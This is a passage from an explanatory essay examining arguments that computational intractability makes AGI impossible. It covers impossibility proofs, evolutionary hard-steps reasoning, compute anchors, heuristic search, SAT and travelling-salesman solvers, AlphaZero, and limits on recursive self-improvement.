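Van Rooij and Guest nevertheless repeated the claim without qualification in 2026, in *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*. They write that the sun will die before anyone creates AGI through machine learning, and they do not address the objection about the distribution. Guerzhoy's reply came out the same year in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which had published the original proof.

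### Could someone repair the proof?

A successful proof would need a precise definition of "human-like", and Guerzhoy regards this as a fundamental barrier. Mathematicians cannot prove much about the distribution of human behaviour until someone specifies it. This distribution is far from arbitrary. For example, the images people see have a hierarchical structure, and chess players mostly make legal moves. A repaired proof would have to show that behaviour with this structure is still hard to learn.

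Inductive bias is another difficulty for such a proof. The no-free-lunch theorems allow a particular learner to suit a particular target. Convolutional networks, for example, learn well from photographs because their design suits natural images. Guerzhoy accepts that we may never find a bias that suits AGI. But that failure would reflect our ingenuity or our luck, and so far nobody has proved that we cannot find one.

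One could also look for a part of human behaviour that no fast learner can predict. People can follow algorithms, and some algorithms scramble information as thoroughly as a cipher. Guerzhoy doubts that this helps, for several reasons:

- Human working memory is small, so it is far from obvious that people can carry out arbitrary algorithms in their heads.
- People use pen and paper for long calculations. If the data include the intermediate steps, learning may become much easier.
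- The complicated algorithms that people do carry out probably exist as computer code already, and the training data could include that code.

Leaving the intermediate steps out of the data can make the problem artificial. If someone encrypts messages with a one-time pad, a secret random key as long as the message, no learner could predict the result without the key. Other people couldn't predict it either, so we learn nothing interesting about intelligence from the learner's failure.

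A further problem with this approach is that Ingenia's algorithm only has to beat chance across all situations combined. A system that handled ordinary conversation well and guessed at ciphers would meet that standard, so an unlearnable part does not make the whole task unlearnable. A proof along these lines would need a stricter standard of success and an argument that an AGI must meet it.

Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved the opposite. Nobody has shown that human behaviour is easy to learn, and a mistake in an impossibility proof is not evidence that current methods will produce AGI. Van Rooij and colleagues have a stronger case against the claim that AGI is inevitable, because nobody has a method that is guaranteed to find it. But their standard for inevitability is a tractable procedure that provably succeeds, and hardly any engineering project meets that standard in advance, so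 AGI could be likely without being inevitable in this sense.

### Are minds too complex to model?

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith reach a similar conclusion with a different argument in their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. As Rapaport (2023) reconstructs it in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, they argue that the only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the brain in software, which requires a mathematical model that predicts the brain's behaviour. They conclude that AGI is impossible because the brain is a complex system, and no mathematical model can adequately predict a complex system.

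In a complex system, as they use the term, averaging behaviour over space and time loses information, and what happens next depends on more than the last step or two. They think these properties defeat machine learning in particular. They say no distribution exists from which anyone could draw adequate training examples of conversation. Van Rooij and colleagues, by contrast, assume Dr. Ingenia has perfect samples from such a distribution and still argue that the task is intractable.

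Rapaport's main criticism is that Landgrebe and Smith confuse two meanings of "cannot". Their evidence is that known kinds of mathematics do not yield good models of complex systems, but they conclude that no mathematics ever could. They support this step by appealing to the authority of Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, who they say ruled out the necessary revolution in mathematics. Landgrebe and Smith also compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine, but such a machine would violate well-tested laws of physics, and they identify no law that AGI would violate.

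Rapaport also denies that an AGI needs a perfect model. Landgrebe and Smith want self-driving cars to have the reliability of a mathematical proof, which human drivers don't have. An AGI only has to perform within the range of human ability, and people manage this with a very incomplete picture of the world. Rapaport adds that a model which left nothing out would be useless for acting, because it would give its user too much irrelevant detail.

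Landgrebe and Smith reply that even an approximate model of a complex system must fail because its errors grow exponentially. Rapaport reads this as a claim about the complexity class NP, but that seems to be a misreading, since exponential growth in errors is different from exponential growth in computing time. A better answer is that prediction and imitation are different tasks. A weather simulation cannot predict whether it will rain in Leeds a year from today, because small errors in the starting conditions soon become large ones, but it can still produce a year of realistic weather. Similarly, an AGI would have to say something sensible itself, not predict what a particular person will say next Tuesday.

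Landgrebe and Smith wrote that it is impossible even to begin collecting enough data to train a neural network to respond appropriately in any conversation. This is one of their more concrete claims, and it now looks wrong. Rapaport observed in 2023 that ChatGPT arguably did this already, although he denied that it understood what it was saying. If AGI means matching human performance, it requires appropriate responses but not understanding.

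Rapaport leaves open how accurate a model must be for a machine to cope with the world as well as people do. His criticism shows that the impossibility argument fails, but it gives no reason to think the required accuracy is achievable.

Both impossibility arguments must also be consistent with the existence of people. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, argues that a physical process on Earth produced beings with human-level language. If producing such beings is intractable, then either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. This argument does not directly undermine the Ingenia theorem, because the theorem concerns learning from samples of human behaviour, which evolution did not have.

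## If general intelligence is hard to find, how did evolution find it?

If P ≠ NP, people who believe general intelligence is intractable can answer Guerzhoy's point about evolution only by accepting that something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. Squark, a pseudonymous forum user writing in the mid-2010s, accepts this in the LessWrong post *Computation complexity of AGI design*, arguing that designing an AGI from scratch may well be intractable and that evolution succeeded through enormous luck. On this view, the luck should not surprise us, because only planets where evolution succeeded have anyone to observe the outcome.

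### The AGI-design conjecture

Squark treats AGI design as an optimisation problem, in which the designer has to find a program that scores highly on a formula for intelligence. The score depends on how well the program performs across a vast range of environments with limited computing resources. Squark conjectures that the work needed to find such a program grows exponentially with the program's length, and guesses that more intelligent programs have higher Levin-Kolmogorov complexity.

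The Levin-Kolmogorov complexity of a string x is the smallest value of

L(p) + log₂ T(p)

over all programs p that print x, where L(p) is the length of p in bits and T(p) is the number of steps it runs for. Here x is the code of the AGI, and p is a program that writes that code. If a 500-bit program could write it in 2¹⁰⁰ steps, the complexity would be at most 600. Levin search would then reach the code after at most about 2⁵⁰⁰ × 2¹⁰⁰ = 2⁶⁰⁰ steps. Each extra bit of complexity doubles that figure.

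Squark supports the conjecture mainly by analogy, arguing that an AGI would be a "magic wand" because we could give it any problem. Mathematics tends to rule out such things, as it probably rules out a fast method for NP-complete problems. Even with a time limit on each program, Solomonoff's universal learner would have exponentially many programs to try. But a commenter points out that people can't solve every problem either, and an AGI only has to match people. The analogy is therefore better evidence against a machine that can solve everything than against AGI.

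To explain how evolution found general intelligence, Squark divides human intelligence into two modules. Natural selection can improve the easy module, E, step by step. The hard module, H, contains most of the complexity and appeared by luck. Before H appeared, our ancestors had an early version of E connected to a crude substitute for H that worked in a narrow range of cases. Once H appeared in some chimp-like ancestor, selection quickly adapted E to it, producing *Homo sapiens*.

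Squark also looks for evidence against this story. If H had appeared almost as soon as its prerequisites existed, it would be hard to believe that H was unlikely. The most recent prerequisite Squark can think of is hands, which Squark dates to about 100 million years ago. Earth has perhaps 600 million years left before the trees die out, so the wait for H was not suspiciously short by comparison.

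If H exists, engineers have no practical way of finding another one. They would have to reverse-engineer the brain and then either improve its easy module or run a copy of H in software and build a new easy module around it. Squark expected this to take a government project on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

### Objections from the comments

Several commenters thought the conjecture addressed the wrong question. One pointed out that an NP-complete problem can be easy except at enormous sizes. Squark agreed that the difficulty of designing AGI might grow exponentially while human-level AGI remained within reach. This is a major concession, because human-level AGI is a fixed target.

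Others objected that designers need only a good enough program, and that many NP-hard optimisation problems have good approximate solutions. Squark mostly accepted this, but thought that a proof of hardness would still be some evidence that AGI is infeasible. A related objection was that random strings have the highest complexity but are trivial to produce. Squark answered that the relevant measure was Levin's, which includes running time. This doesn't answer the objection, because a typical random string of 1,000 bits also scores about 1,000 on Levin's measure, and tossing a coin 1,000 times will produce one. High complexity makes AGI hard to find only if adequate programs are also rare, and Squark gave no estimate of their rarity.

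Another objection was that the argument seems to rule out narrow AI, such as chess programs and object recognition, which engineers had already built. Squark replied that narrow systems do nothing like Solomonoff induction, whereas people find patterns of almost any kind. But as a commenter pointed out, it is unclear whether the brain does anything like Solomonoff induction, and statistical methods can find complicated patterns without it.

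One commenter pointed out that computers of the time could beat people at chess but could not do some things wolves can, such as recognise objects in a jungle. This suggested that the abilities chimps share with wolves were harder to engineer than whatever separates people from chimps. Squark replied that there was probably a hard step somewhere, even if it was not between chimps and people.

### What can we infer from our own existence?

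Squark had not yet read the most relevant paper on the subject, and after reading it called the post's treatment of luck "unforgivably oversimplified". In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) examine the argument, made by Hans Moravec and David Chalmers among others, that engineers should be able to produce intelligence because blind evolution did. They compare a universe where human-level intelligence develops on most planets with life to one where it develops on only one such planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Either way, every civilisation will find that evolution succeeded on its own planet. This is an observation selection effect, because the evidence reaches us only if a particular outcome has occurred.

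How much we can infer depends on an unsettled question about probability. Suppose God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people in numbered rooms if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails. You wake up in one of these rooms.

Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were a random member of the people who exist. Before you see your room number, heads and tails are equally likely. If you then find that you are in one of the first ten rooms, heads becomes 100 times as likely as tails, because everyone would be in those rooms after heads but only 1% of people would be after tails. The self-indication assumption adds that your existence is evidence for hypotheses with more observers. Tails then starts out 100 times as likely as heads, and finding that you are in one of the first ten rooms makes the two equally likely.

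The self-indication assumption decisively favours the view that intelligence is easy to evolve. If it is easy, there are about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many planets with observers like us as if it is hard, so the assumption multiplies the odds of easy evolution by 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Almost no biological evidence could outweigh that. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that such a strong conclusion from so little evidence may seem objectionable. The assumption also implies that anyone who gives the slightest chance to a world with infinitely many observers like us should be certain that it exists. Because of these implications, the case for AGI should not rest on the self-indication assumption.

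Under the self-sampling assumption, our own existence is not evidence about how hard intelligence is to evolve, but the intelligence of other animals can be. Selection effects guarantee only that intelligence evolved among our ancestors. Our last common ancestor with octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses have large nervous systems, use tools and communicate visually. Crows, whose line split from ours about 300 million years ago, also make tools. A captive crow named Betty, without being trained to, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube.

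So evolution probably did not need extraordinary luck to get from simple nervous systems to fairly clever animals, even though engineers found many animal abilities difficult to reproduce. In slides on the same subject, Shulman lists three remaining possibilities. Human-level intelligence may be fairly easy to evolve, it may be a hard step beyond the level of chimps and crows, or evolution may have been lucky in producing a common ancestor whose nervous system was easy to extend. Squark's explanation is the second. The fact that only humans reached this level is weak evidence for it, because the first species to develop technology may prevent others from following, and humans have already caused many extinctions.

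### How many lucky steps?

The timing of evolution provides another test. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that people had appeared about halfway through the Sun's lifetime. If intelligence usually evolved much faster than that, we should expect to find ourselves on a younger Earth. Carter saw no connection between the typical time for intelligence to evolve and the Sun's lifetime, so he thought the two were unlikely to be close. He concluded that the typical time is far longer, and that our ancestors passed through one or more "hard steps", each of which would normally take longer than the time available.

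The economist Robin Hanson illustrates what happens to such steps with a burglar who has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error. On average the locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. Almost every attempt fails, but in a typical success the three hardest locks take similar times, such as 0.25, 0.28 and 0.32 hours. Even a lock that normally took a million years would take about as long as the other hard locks, because we are counting only burglars who finished within the hour.

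The calculation is short. If n hard steps must happen in order, and their average waiting times are τ₁ to τₙ, the chance of completing them all within time t is approximately

tⁿ / (n! × τ₁ × τ₂ × … × τₙ).

If a planet completes them within its habitable lifetime t₀, the chance that it had done so by an earlier time tₑ is (tₑ/t₀)ⁿ. The waiting times cancel out, so we can learn about the number of steps from the timing, but not about how hard each one was.

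Humans appeared roughly four fifths of the way through the period in which Earth can support complex life. With seven hard steps, the chance of finishing that early would be 0.8⁷, or 21%. With 20 steps it would be about 1%, and with 100 steps about two in ten billion. Human evolution therefore can't have depended on hundreds of separate lucky steps. Shulman and Bostrom add that at most one hard step is likely to have occurred in the six million years since our last common ancestor with chimps. Squark's scenario requires exactly one, which can be arbitrarily hard under this calculation.

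### Were there any hard steps?

*A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) questions whether our ancestors needed such luck. It considers the five steps most often proposed as improbable: the origins of life, of photosynthesis that releases oxygen, of complex cells, of animals and of *Homo sapiens*. Each apparently happened only once, which biologists often take as a sign that it was improbable. But other lineages may have made the same step and died out, or the first to succeed may have taken all the available space.

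They illustrate the first possibility with an amoeba called *Paulinella*. Biologists long believed that only one lineage had turned captured bacteria into the structures that plants and algae use for photosynthesis. *Paulinella* seems to have done this independently, some 90 to 140 million years ago, and only three photosynthetic species are known. If they had lived and died out a billion years earlier, we would probably not know they had existed.

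Mills and colleagues also suggest a reason humans appeared so late that Carter did not consider. People need at least half of today's oxygen level to live somewhere permanently, and the atmosphere reached that level reliably only about 400 million years ago, after 91% of Earth's history had passed. Intelligence might evolve quickly once a planet's conditions allow it. They present this as a testable alternative to the hard-steps model, not a refutation of it.

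Hanson accepts in Overcoming Bias' *Life Without Hard Steps?* that any single step may have had to wait for oxygen or something similar. But he replies that the five candidates are spaced fairly evenly, at intervals averaging 0.84 billion years, and that Earth has about a billion habitable years left. Hard steps would produce this pattern, which would otherwise be a coincidence. Hanson also argues that an apparently empty universe requires a large improbability somewhere. These points are reasonable, but a handful of intervals is not much evidence, and the improbability could lie in the origin of life.

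That last possibility matters for AI because engineers can skip most of the candidate steps. A computer runs on electricity and needs neither photosynthesis nor complex cells. Even if the first three steps were very improbable, that would be almost no evidence of how hard it is to find a program for intelligence.

### How much computation did evolution use?

If evolution did not need much luck to produce intelligence, the computation in its search might be a rough upper limit on what engineers need. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated this amount as one of several guides to the computation needed to train an AI system that could transform the economy. The estimate assumes that about 10²¹ animals were alive at any time, each with the computing power of a nematode worm. Together they would have performed about 10²⁵ operations a second, or 10⁴¹ operations over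 10¹⁶ seconds.

A human lifetime involves far less computation. Cotra's central estimate for the brain was about 10¹⁵ operations a second, which gives 10²⁴ over 32 years. *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* reports a median estimate of 10²⁷, which allows for artificial systems being less efficient than biological ones.

In mid-2026, Epoch AI listed Grok 4's training run as the largest known, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. That is half of Cotra's lifetime estimate and about 500 times the figure before the allowance. The estimate for evolution, 10⁴¹, is 200 trillion times the size of that run. The largest runs have grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, they would take another 20 years to reach the evolution estimate, if anyone could pay for them.

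Neither estimate is a firm limit. A newborn brain already contains the results of evolution's search, so the lifetime figure assumes that engineers begin with an equally good learner. The evolution figure counts only computation inside nervous systems. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* collects later criticisms, including one estimate of 10⁴⁵ operations if engineers also had to simulate the environment, and another that adds as many as six orders of magnitude for luck. If evolution succeeds on only one planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, repeating Earth's search once would almost certainly fail.

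On the other hand, evolution was not directed at producing intelligence. Much of the selection was for other traits, such as better immune systems, and mutations that had always been lethal kept occurring. Shulman and Bostrom think engineers could avoid enough of this waste to reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or even 25 orders of magnitude, but they know of no good way to estimate the reduction.

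### Systems that do not copy the brain

If Squark is right, nobody should be able to build a generally intelligent program without copying H. Today's leading AI systems use artificial neurons, which are loosely inspired by biology, but their designers did not reverse-engineer the brain. Squark cited theorem proving as an example of creative work that narrow AI failed at, but AI models have since proved VP ≠ VNP, the algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP that Fortnow discussed in November 2026. A defender of the conjecture could say that H is whatever these systems still lack. But H was supposed to contain most of the complexity of human intelligence, and that becomes harder to believe as AI systems gain more of the abilities they lacked.

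A better defence is that these systems did copy the brain, by learning from text that people wrote. A program that prints a trained network from nothing must contain the training data or some way of generating it, so the network's Levin-Kolmogorov complexity, the measure Squark uses, could be enormous. Engineers, however, do not have to search for the data, because people have already written it. Given the data, they need only the training code and computing time, and even 5 × 10²⁶ steps add just 89 bits to the measure.

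A program can therefore be extremely complex by this measure and still be feasible to produce. If human text contains enough information about H, engineers can obtain H without scanning a brain. Squark's practical conclusion would then apply only to abilities that leave too little trace in what people write and do, and Squark did not identify any such abilities.

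## How do heuristics solve problems that are intractable in the worst case?

People feared that exponential searches would defeat AI long before Squark's conjecture. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reviewed AI research for Britain's Science Research Council and blamed many of its disappointments on the "combinatorial explosion". Programs that worked on toy problems failed on realistic ones because the number of ways to combine facts or moves grew so quickly with the size of the problem. Lighthill thought the programs that did succeed relied on knowledge that people had built in for that particular problem. His report contributed to deep cuts in British AI research.

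Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two of the field's founders, saw the same danger but thought that intelligence consisted largely of avoiding it. In the 1950s they and Cliff Shaw wrote Logic Theorist, a program that looked for proofs in logic. It worked backwards from the theorem to statements that would imply it and dropped lines of reasoning that looked unpromising, because listing every possible proof would have taken far too long. This is heuristic search, which uses rules of thumb to choose which possibilities to examine. Logic Theorist proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*.

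Simon also questioned whether people need the best answer. Satisficing means setting a standard and accepting the first option that meets it. The diner who insisted on the best salad needed 34 years to consider them all. If one salad in a thousand is good enough, a diner who considers random salads at one per second needs about 17 minutes on average. Adding ingredients to the bar doesn't change this average, provided that good salads stay equally common. But satisficing is little help when acceptable answers are rare, as in a Sudoku, which has only one solution and where a grid that breaks even one rule is wrong.

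Lighthill was right that programs needed knowledge to keep their searches small. But programs have since become much better at extracting that knowledge from the problem itself or from experience.

### Learning from dead ends

Modern SAT solvers work out new conditions from their own failures. Suppose an organiser is choosing among 25 possible wedding guests, which allows 33,554,432 guest lists. Twenty of the guests have conditions that involve only each other. The other five are subject to these:

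- If Cara comes, Dan must come.
- If Cara comes, Eve must come.
- If Dan and Eve both come, Finn must come.
- Ana and Finn can't both come.

A solver might proceed as follows.

1. It guesses that Ana comes. The last condition then rules Finn out. Drawing such forced conclusions is called propagation.
2. It makes guesses about the twenty other guests and meets no contradiction.
3. It guesses that Cara comes. Propagation brings in Dan and Eve, and they require Finn, who is already out.
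4. It traces the contradiction back. Cara's presence forces Dan's and Eve's, which together force Finn's. The solver therefore adds a learned clause: if Cara comes, Finn must come.
5. It returns to the point just after step 1. Finn is out, so the learned clause rules Cara out at once.

The guesses in step 2 had nothing to do with the contradiction. Without the learned clause, a solver could reach the same dead end again for each of the 1,048,576 combinations of the twenty other guests. The clause rules them all out at once. João Marques-Silva and Karem Sakallah introduced this method in 1996, and later solvers added better heuristics for choosing the next guess.

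The method can handle enormous problems. In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern cites a 2012 study by Jussi Rintanen, who translated planning problems into SAT. One satellite problem had 19.89 million variables, and the number of possible true/false assignments has about six million digits. Rintanen's planner found a plan in 14.5 seconds, not counting the translation, and never had to undo a guess. In an airport problem with 1.12 million variables, it proved that no plan of a certain length existed.

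The number of variables, however, is a poor guide to difficulty. Suppose a formula encodes the claim that 30 pigeons can each have their own hole when there are only 29 holes. It has 870 variables, one for each pairing of a pigeon with a hole, and is obviously impossible to satisfy. But Armin Haken proved in 1985 that the kind of step-by-step reasoning these solvers use needs exponentially many steps to refute such formulas as the number of pigeons grows. A program that can count refutes them immediately. So a heuristic's success depends on how well it suits the problem, much as a learner's success depends on its inductive bias.

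### Almost the shortest tour

The travelling-salesman problem is to find the shortest route that visits every city in a set once and returns to the start. For 85,900 cities, the number of possible routes has more than 386,000 digits. In 2006 David Applegate and colleagues solved one problem of this size, which came from the manufacture of a computer chip, and proved that no shorter route existed.

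They proved this without examining every tour by first solving an easier problem, which dropped some of the requirements for a tour. The best solution to that problem could not be longer than the best tour, so its length was a lower limit. They then raised this limit by adding back conditions that every tour satisfies, and by splitting the problem into cases where necessary, until it equalled the length of the best tour they had found. The work still took about 136 years of processor time, spread over many machines.

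Finding a tour close to the shortest takes much less computation. A simple heuristic starts with any tour, removes two legs and reconnects the pieces the other way if that makes the tour shorter. It repeats this until no such change helps. A more powerful program by Keld Helsgaun can swap five legs at once, and for each city it tries only a few promising neighbours. By 2007 it had found a tour of 1,904,711 cities and towns around the world that was at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest. The tour is about 7.5 million kilometres long, so the shortest one is at most about 3,600 kilometres shorter. Nobody knows the exact length of the shortest tour, so the percentage is calculated from a lower limit on that length.

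Approximation works so well here partly because the problem gets easier as the distances become more like those on a real map. If travel costs between cities can be any numbers, no fast method can guarantee a tour within any fixed percentage of the cheapest, unless P = NP. If a direct trip never costs more than a detour, fast methods can guarantee a tour within 50% of the cheapest, but guaranteeing one within 0.8% is NP-hard. For straight-line distances on a flat map, Sanjeev Arora showed in 1996 that a polynomial-time method can guarantee a tour within any percentage you choose. Helsgaun's program has no such guarantee, but it is far more practical than the methods that have one.

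### Heuristics that a machine learns

People devised the heuristics in these examples. AlphaZero, which the AI company DeepMind presented in 2017, learned its own heuristics for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. These games are intractable in the worst case when the board can be any size. AlphaZero began with only the rules and learned by playing against itself.

Its neural network looks at a position and produces two things: a probability for each legal move, and an estimate of the game's result from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). When AlphaZero looks ahead, it explores the move with the highest value of

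Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n).

Q is the average estimated result from exploring the move so far, and P is the network's probability for it. N is the number of times the search has tried any move from this position, n is the number of times it has tried this move, and c is a constant.

Suppose c is 1 and the search has made 100 tries from a position. Move A has had 70 of those tries, with a Q of 0.30 and a P of 0.5, so it scores 0.37. Move B has had the other 30, with a Q of 0.28 and a P of 0.4, so it scores 0.41. The search therefore tries B next, because B's Q is almost as high and B has had fewer tries. An untried move with a P of 0.001 and a starting Q of 0 scores only 0.01. The search will probably never try it or examine the huge number of positions that could follow.

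The search usually picks better moves than the network does by itself. AlphaZero therefore trains the network to match the search's choices and to predict who won each game. The improved network then guides the search better. In a 1,000-game chess match against the conventional program Stockfish, reported in 2018, AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. It examined about 60,000 positions a second, compared with about 60 million for Stockfish.

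A learned heuristic that works on typical inputs can still fail badly on unusual ones, which an adversary can deliberately produce. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent specifically to beat KataGo, a Go program of similar design that plays better than any human. The opponent won over 97% of its games against KataGo, mostly by steering it into odd positions that it misjudged, even though amateurs could easily beat the opponent themselves. People have since learned to beat KataGo the same way.

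### Does complexity put a ceiling on AI?

The science-fiction writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears* that complexity will prevent AI from improving itself explosively. In the original version, from early 2014, he supposes that the difficulty of designing a mind grows as the square of its ability. An AI twice as able as the whole team that built it could then design a successor only 70% as able as itself.

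The 70% figure seems to be a mistake. It follows if a mind of ability d can design one of ability √d, because √2 is about 70% of 2. But under that rule the team, with ability 1, could only have designed a mind of ability 1, and the argument began with the team designing an AI of ability 2. Gwern objects more simply that the AI could copy itself and get a successor 100% as able.

Naam corrects the figure in an updated version. If the team of ability 1 can design a mind of ability 2, a mind of ability d can design one of ability 2√d in the same time.

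| Designer's ability | Ability of the mind it designs | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the team) | 2 | 100% |
| 2 | 2.83 | 41% |
| 2.83 | 3.36 | 19% |
| 3.36 | 3.67 | 9% |

The improvements keep shrinking and ability never passes 4, which is twice that of the first AI.

This ceiling depends on giving every generation the same time and resources, an assumption Gwern criticises. Under the same square law, a mind of ability 4 can design one of ability 8 in four times as long, or four copies could do it in the original time if they can share the work efficiently. Squared difficulty would therefore slow self-improvement without stopping it. Exponential difficulty would be a much more serious obstacle, because each further unit of ability would multiply the work by a constant. Nobody has measured how the difficulty grows. In *The singularity is still closer than it appears*, a friendly rebuttal,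 Hertling (2014) compares the question to estimating the number of alien civilisations, where the answer depends on several probabilities that nobody knows well.

Naam's best real-world example is Intel, which used tens of thousands of people and probably millions of processor cores to design better processors. Performance kept doubling at roughly constant intervals. That is exponential growth, though not an explosion, whereas the model in the table would have predicted a halt. The industry maintained this pace by adding resources. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues calculated in 2020 that each doubling of chip density required 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

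None of this is an argument against AGI, and Naam fully accepts that human-level minds in software are possible. Gwern also describes a broader argument that even superhuman AI would be unimportant, and thinks every step of it is doubtful or false. The argument is that most useful tasks are NP-hard or worse, so the best agent can solve only slightly larger problems than its rivals and therefore earns only slightly greater rewards, which have little effect in the long run.

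The first step assumes that an agent needs exact answers to the worst cases. SAT solvers and travelling-salesman programs often do well without a worst-case guarantee. A method can also specialise. Sorting a million items by comparing pairs takes at least about 18.5 million comparisons in the worst case. But if the items are exam marks from 0 to 100, a computer can count how often each mark occurs, which takes about a million steps. Sometimes people can change the problem. A warehouse robot that is bad at finding its way can follow white lines painted on the floor.

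Gwern also replies that two agents can face the same growth in difficulty and still differ greatly in speed. Better code and specialised chips can make a program thousands of times faster. This reply is good for problems whose work grows as n², but much weaker for brute-force search over 2ⁿ candidates, where the extra speed lets the program handle only a few more items in the same time.

The last steps of the argument fail because small advantages can have large effects. By the standard rating formula, the best chess program of 2016 would have scored about 94% against Magnus Carlsen at his peak. Gwern calculates that it would have won a five-game match about 99.8% of the time. Similarly, a shipping company with a profit margin of only a few per cent can gain a major advantage by cutting its costs by 1% or 2%.

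These replies refute the claim that complexity theory alone keeps AI weak, but they don't show that every important task has a shortcut. lazygraduatestudent, an anonymous forum user who studies complexity theory, accepts Gwern's caveats but objects that many problems really are hard in practice, and that theory often explains why. The user gives the example of chaotic systems, which AI may never be able to predict very well. People can't predict them well either, so this would limit a superintelligence more than an AGI. Protein folding, which Naam cited as a hard problem, has since turned out to be largely predictable.

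### Is "heuristic" an explanation?

Psychologists face a related problem when a theory holds that people choose the best available plan, but finding that plan is NP-hard. Defenders of the theory often reply that people use heuristics. Iris van Rooij, Cory Wright and Todd Wareham object to this reply in *Intractability and the use of heuristics in psychological explanations* (2012). If P ≠ NP, no fast heuristic finds the best plan in every case. So either people sometimes choose a different plan, and the theory is wrong about what they do, or they only meet cases in which the heuristic works. In the second case, the theory should specify those cases and show that they are easy, which takes more than calling the process heuristic.

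Van Rooij prefers to revise the theory by identifying a quantity that stays small in the cases people meet. Suppose a museum has 1,000 junctions joined by 5,000 corridors, and every corridor needs a guard at one end or the other. Ten guards can be placed in about 2.6 × 10²³ ways, and the general problem is NP-hard. But a program can pick an unguarded corridor, try a guard at each end, and then do the same for another unguarded corridor. It makes at most ten such choices in a row, which gives 1,024 combinations and roughly 5 million steps. The work grows exponentially with the number of guards but only in proportion to the size of the museum.

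This is a good objection, and it also applies to AGI. Someone who says that AGI must be feasible because people get by with heuristics has not explained which heuristics, or why known training methods should find them. But an engineer can discover that a heuristic works before anyone can explain why. Rintanen's planner solved its problems whether or not a theorist had described what made them easy. The lack of an explanation therefore does not show that a heuristic will perform badly.

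Even approximate answers can be hard to guarantee. In 2002 Subhash Khot proposed the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns conditions that link pairs of variables. Suppose each person at a table picks a digit from 0 to 9, and one condition is that Bo's digit must be Al's plus 3, starting again from 0 after 9. If all the conditions can hold together, the digits are easy to find, because choosing Al's determines Bo's and so on round the table. But if only 99% of the conditions can hold together, then according to the conjecture it is NP-hard to satisfy even 1%, provided that people can choose from enough numbers. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) explains that the problem can stay extremely hard even when a poor approximation would be enough.

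OpenAI released an AI proof of the conjecture in October 2026. As Aaronson explains in *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the proof implies that for many optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than a standard technique called semidefinite programming is NP-hard. One example is dividing people into two teams so that as many pairs of rivals as possible are on opposite sides. Tossing a coin for each person separates half the pairs on average. In 1995 Michel Goemans and David Williamson used semidefinite programming to guarantee about 87.8% of the maximum, and if P ≠ NP, no fast method can guarantee 88%.

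That guarantee has to hold for even the hardest possible set of rivalries. For an ordinary set, a fast method may separate 99% of the maximum, or find the best division and prove that it is the best, as Applegate and colleagues did with their tour. The theorem rules out a guarantee that covers every case, but it doesn't show how often hard cases arise. People have no method with such a guarantee either.

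### What is a better exponent worth?

Like the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, another discovery of October 2026 made little difference in practice. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three of n numbers add up to zero, and the textbook method takes about n² steps. The all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the shortest distance between every pair of n places in a network, and the textbook method takes about n³ steps. After decades of only slight improvements, theorists hypothesised that nobody could lower either exponent. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, refute both hypotheses with an algorithm, discovered by Anthropic's model Claude, that lowers the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995.

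For a list of a million numbers, n¹·⁹⁹⁹² is about 1% smaller than n². The list would need about 10³⁷⁶ numbers before the new exponent halved the work, and even this estimate is too generous because it ignores constant factors, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams describe as enormous. *Thin matrix products up to D <= N^0.172* (2026) later lowered the 3SUM exponent to about 1.9945, which would halve the work at about 10⁵⁵ numbers, more than the number of atoms in the Earth. *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)* (Chan, Itakura and colleagues, 2026) explains a different algorithm in about five pages, so the methods may still improve a great deal.

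Navigation programs prepare a road map in advance by ranking its junctions and adding shortcuts between the important ones. They can then find an exact shortest route across a continent in well under a second. This works because road networks have a hierarchy, with a few main roads carrying most long journeys, whereas an arbitrary network may not have one.

The refutation also weakens arguments that treat a long failure to find a faster method as proof that none exists. The new algorithm relies on a faster way to solve a problem about triangles in networks, which many theorists had considered one of the most reliably hard in their field. Alman and Vassilevska Williams write that the evidence had "seemed good". Arguments that AGI is infeasible often rely on similar evidence, based on far less research effort.

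### Finding a needle without searching the haystack

In 1939 Ott-Heinrich Keller posed the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns maps that take each point in space to another point using formulas that only add and multiply. The conjecture was that if such a map stretches or shrinks volumes by the same non-zero factor everywhere, then another map of the same kind can undo it. By July 2026 a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that the conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao noted that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify and highly unlikely to be found by brute force.

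A small calculation makes the second point plausible. Suppose each term in a formula multiplies at most five coordinates, and every coefficient is −1, 0 or 1. In three dimensions there are about 10⁸⁰ such maps, and almost all of them are useless. Checking one candidate takes little work, but checking them all would be infeasible, so some method must have directed the search towards a promising part of the space.

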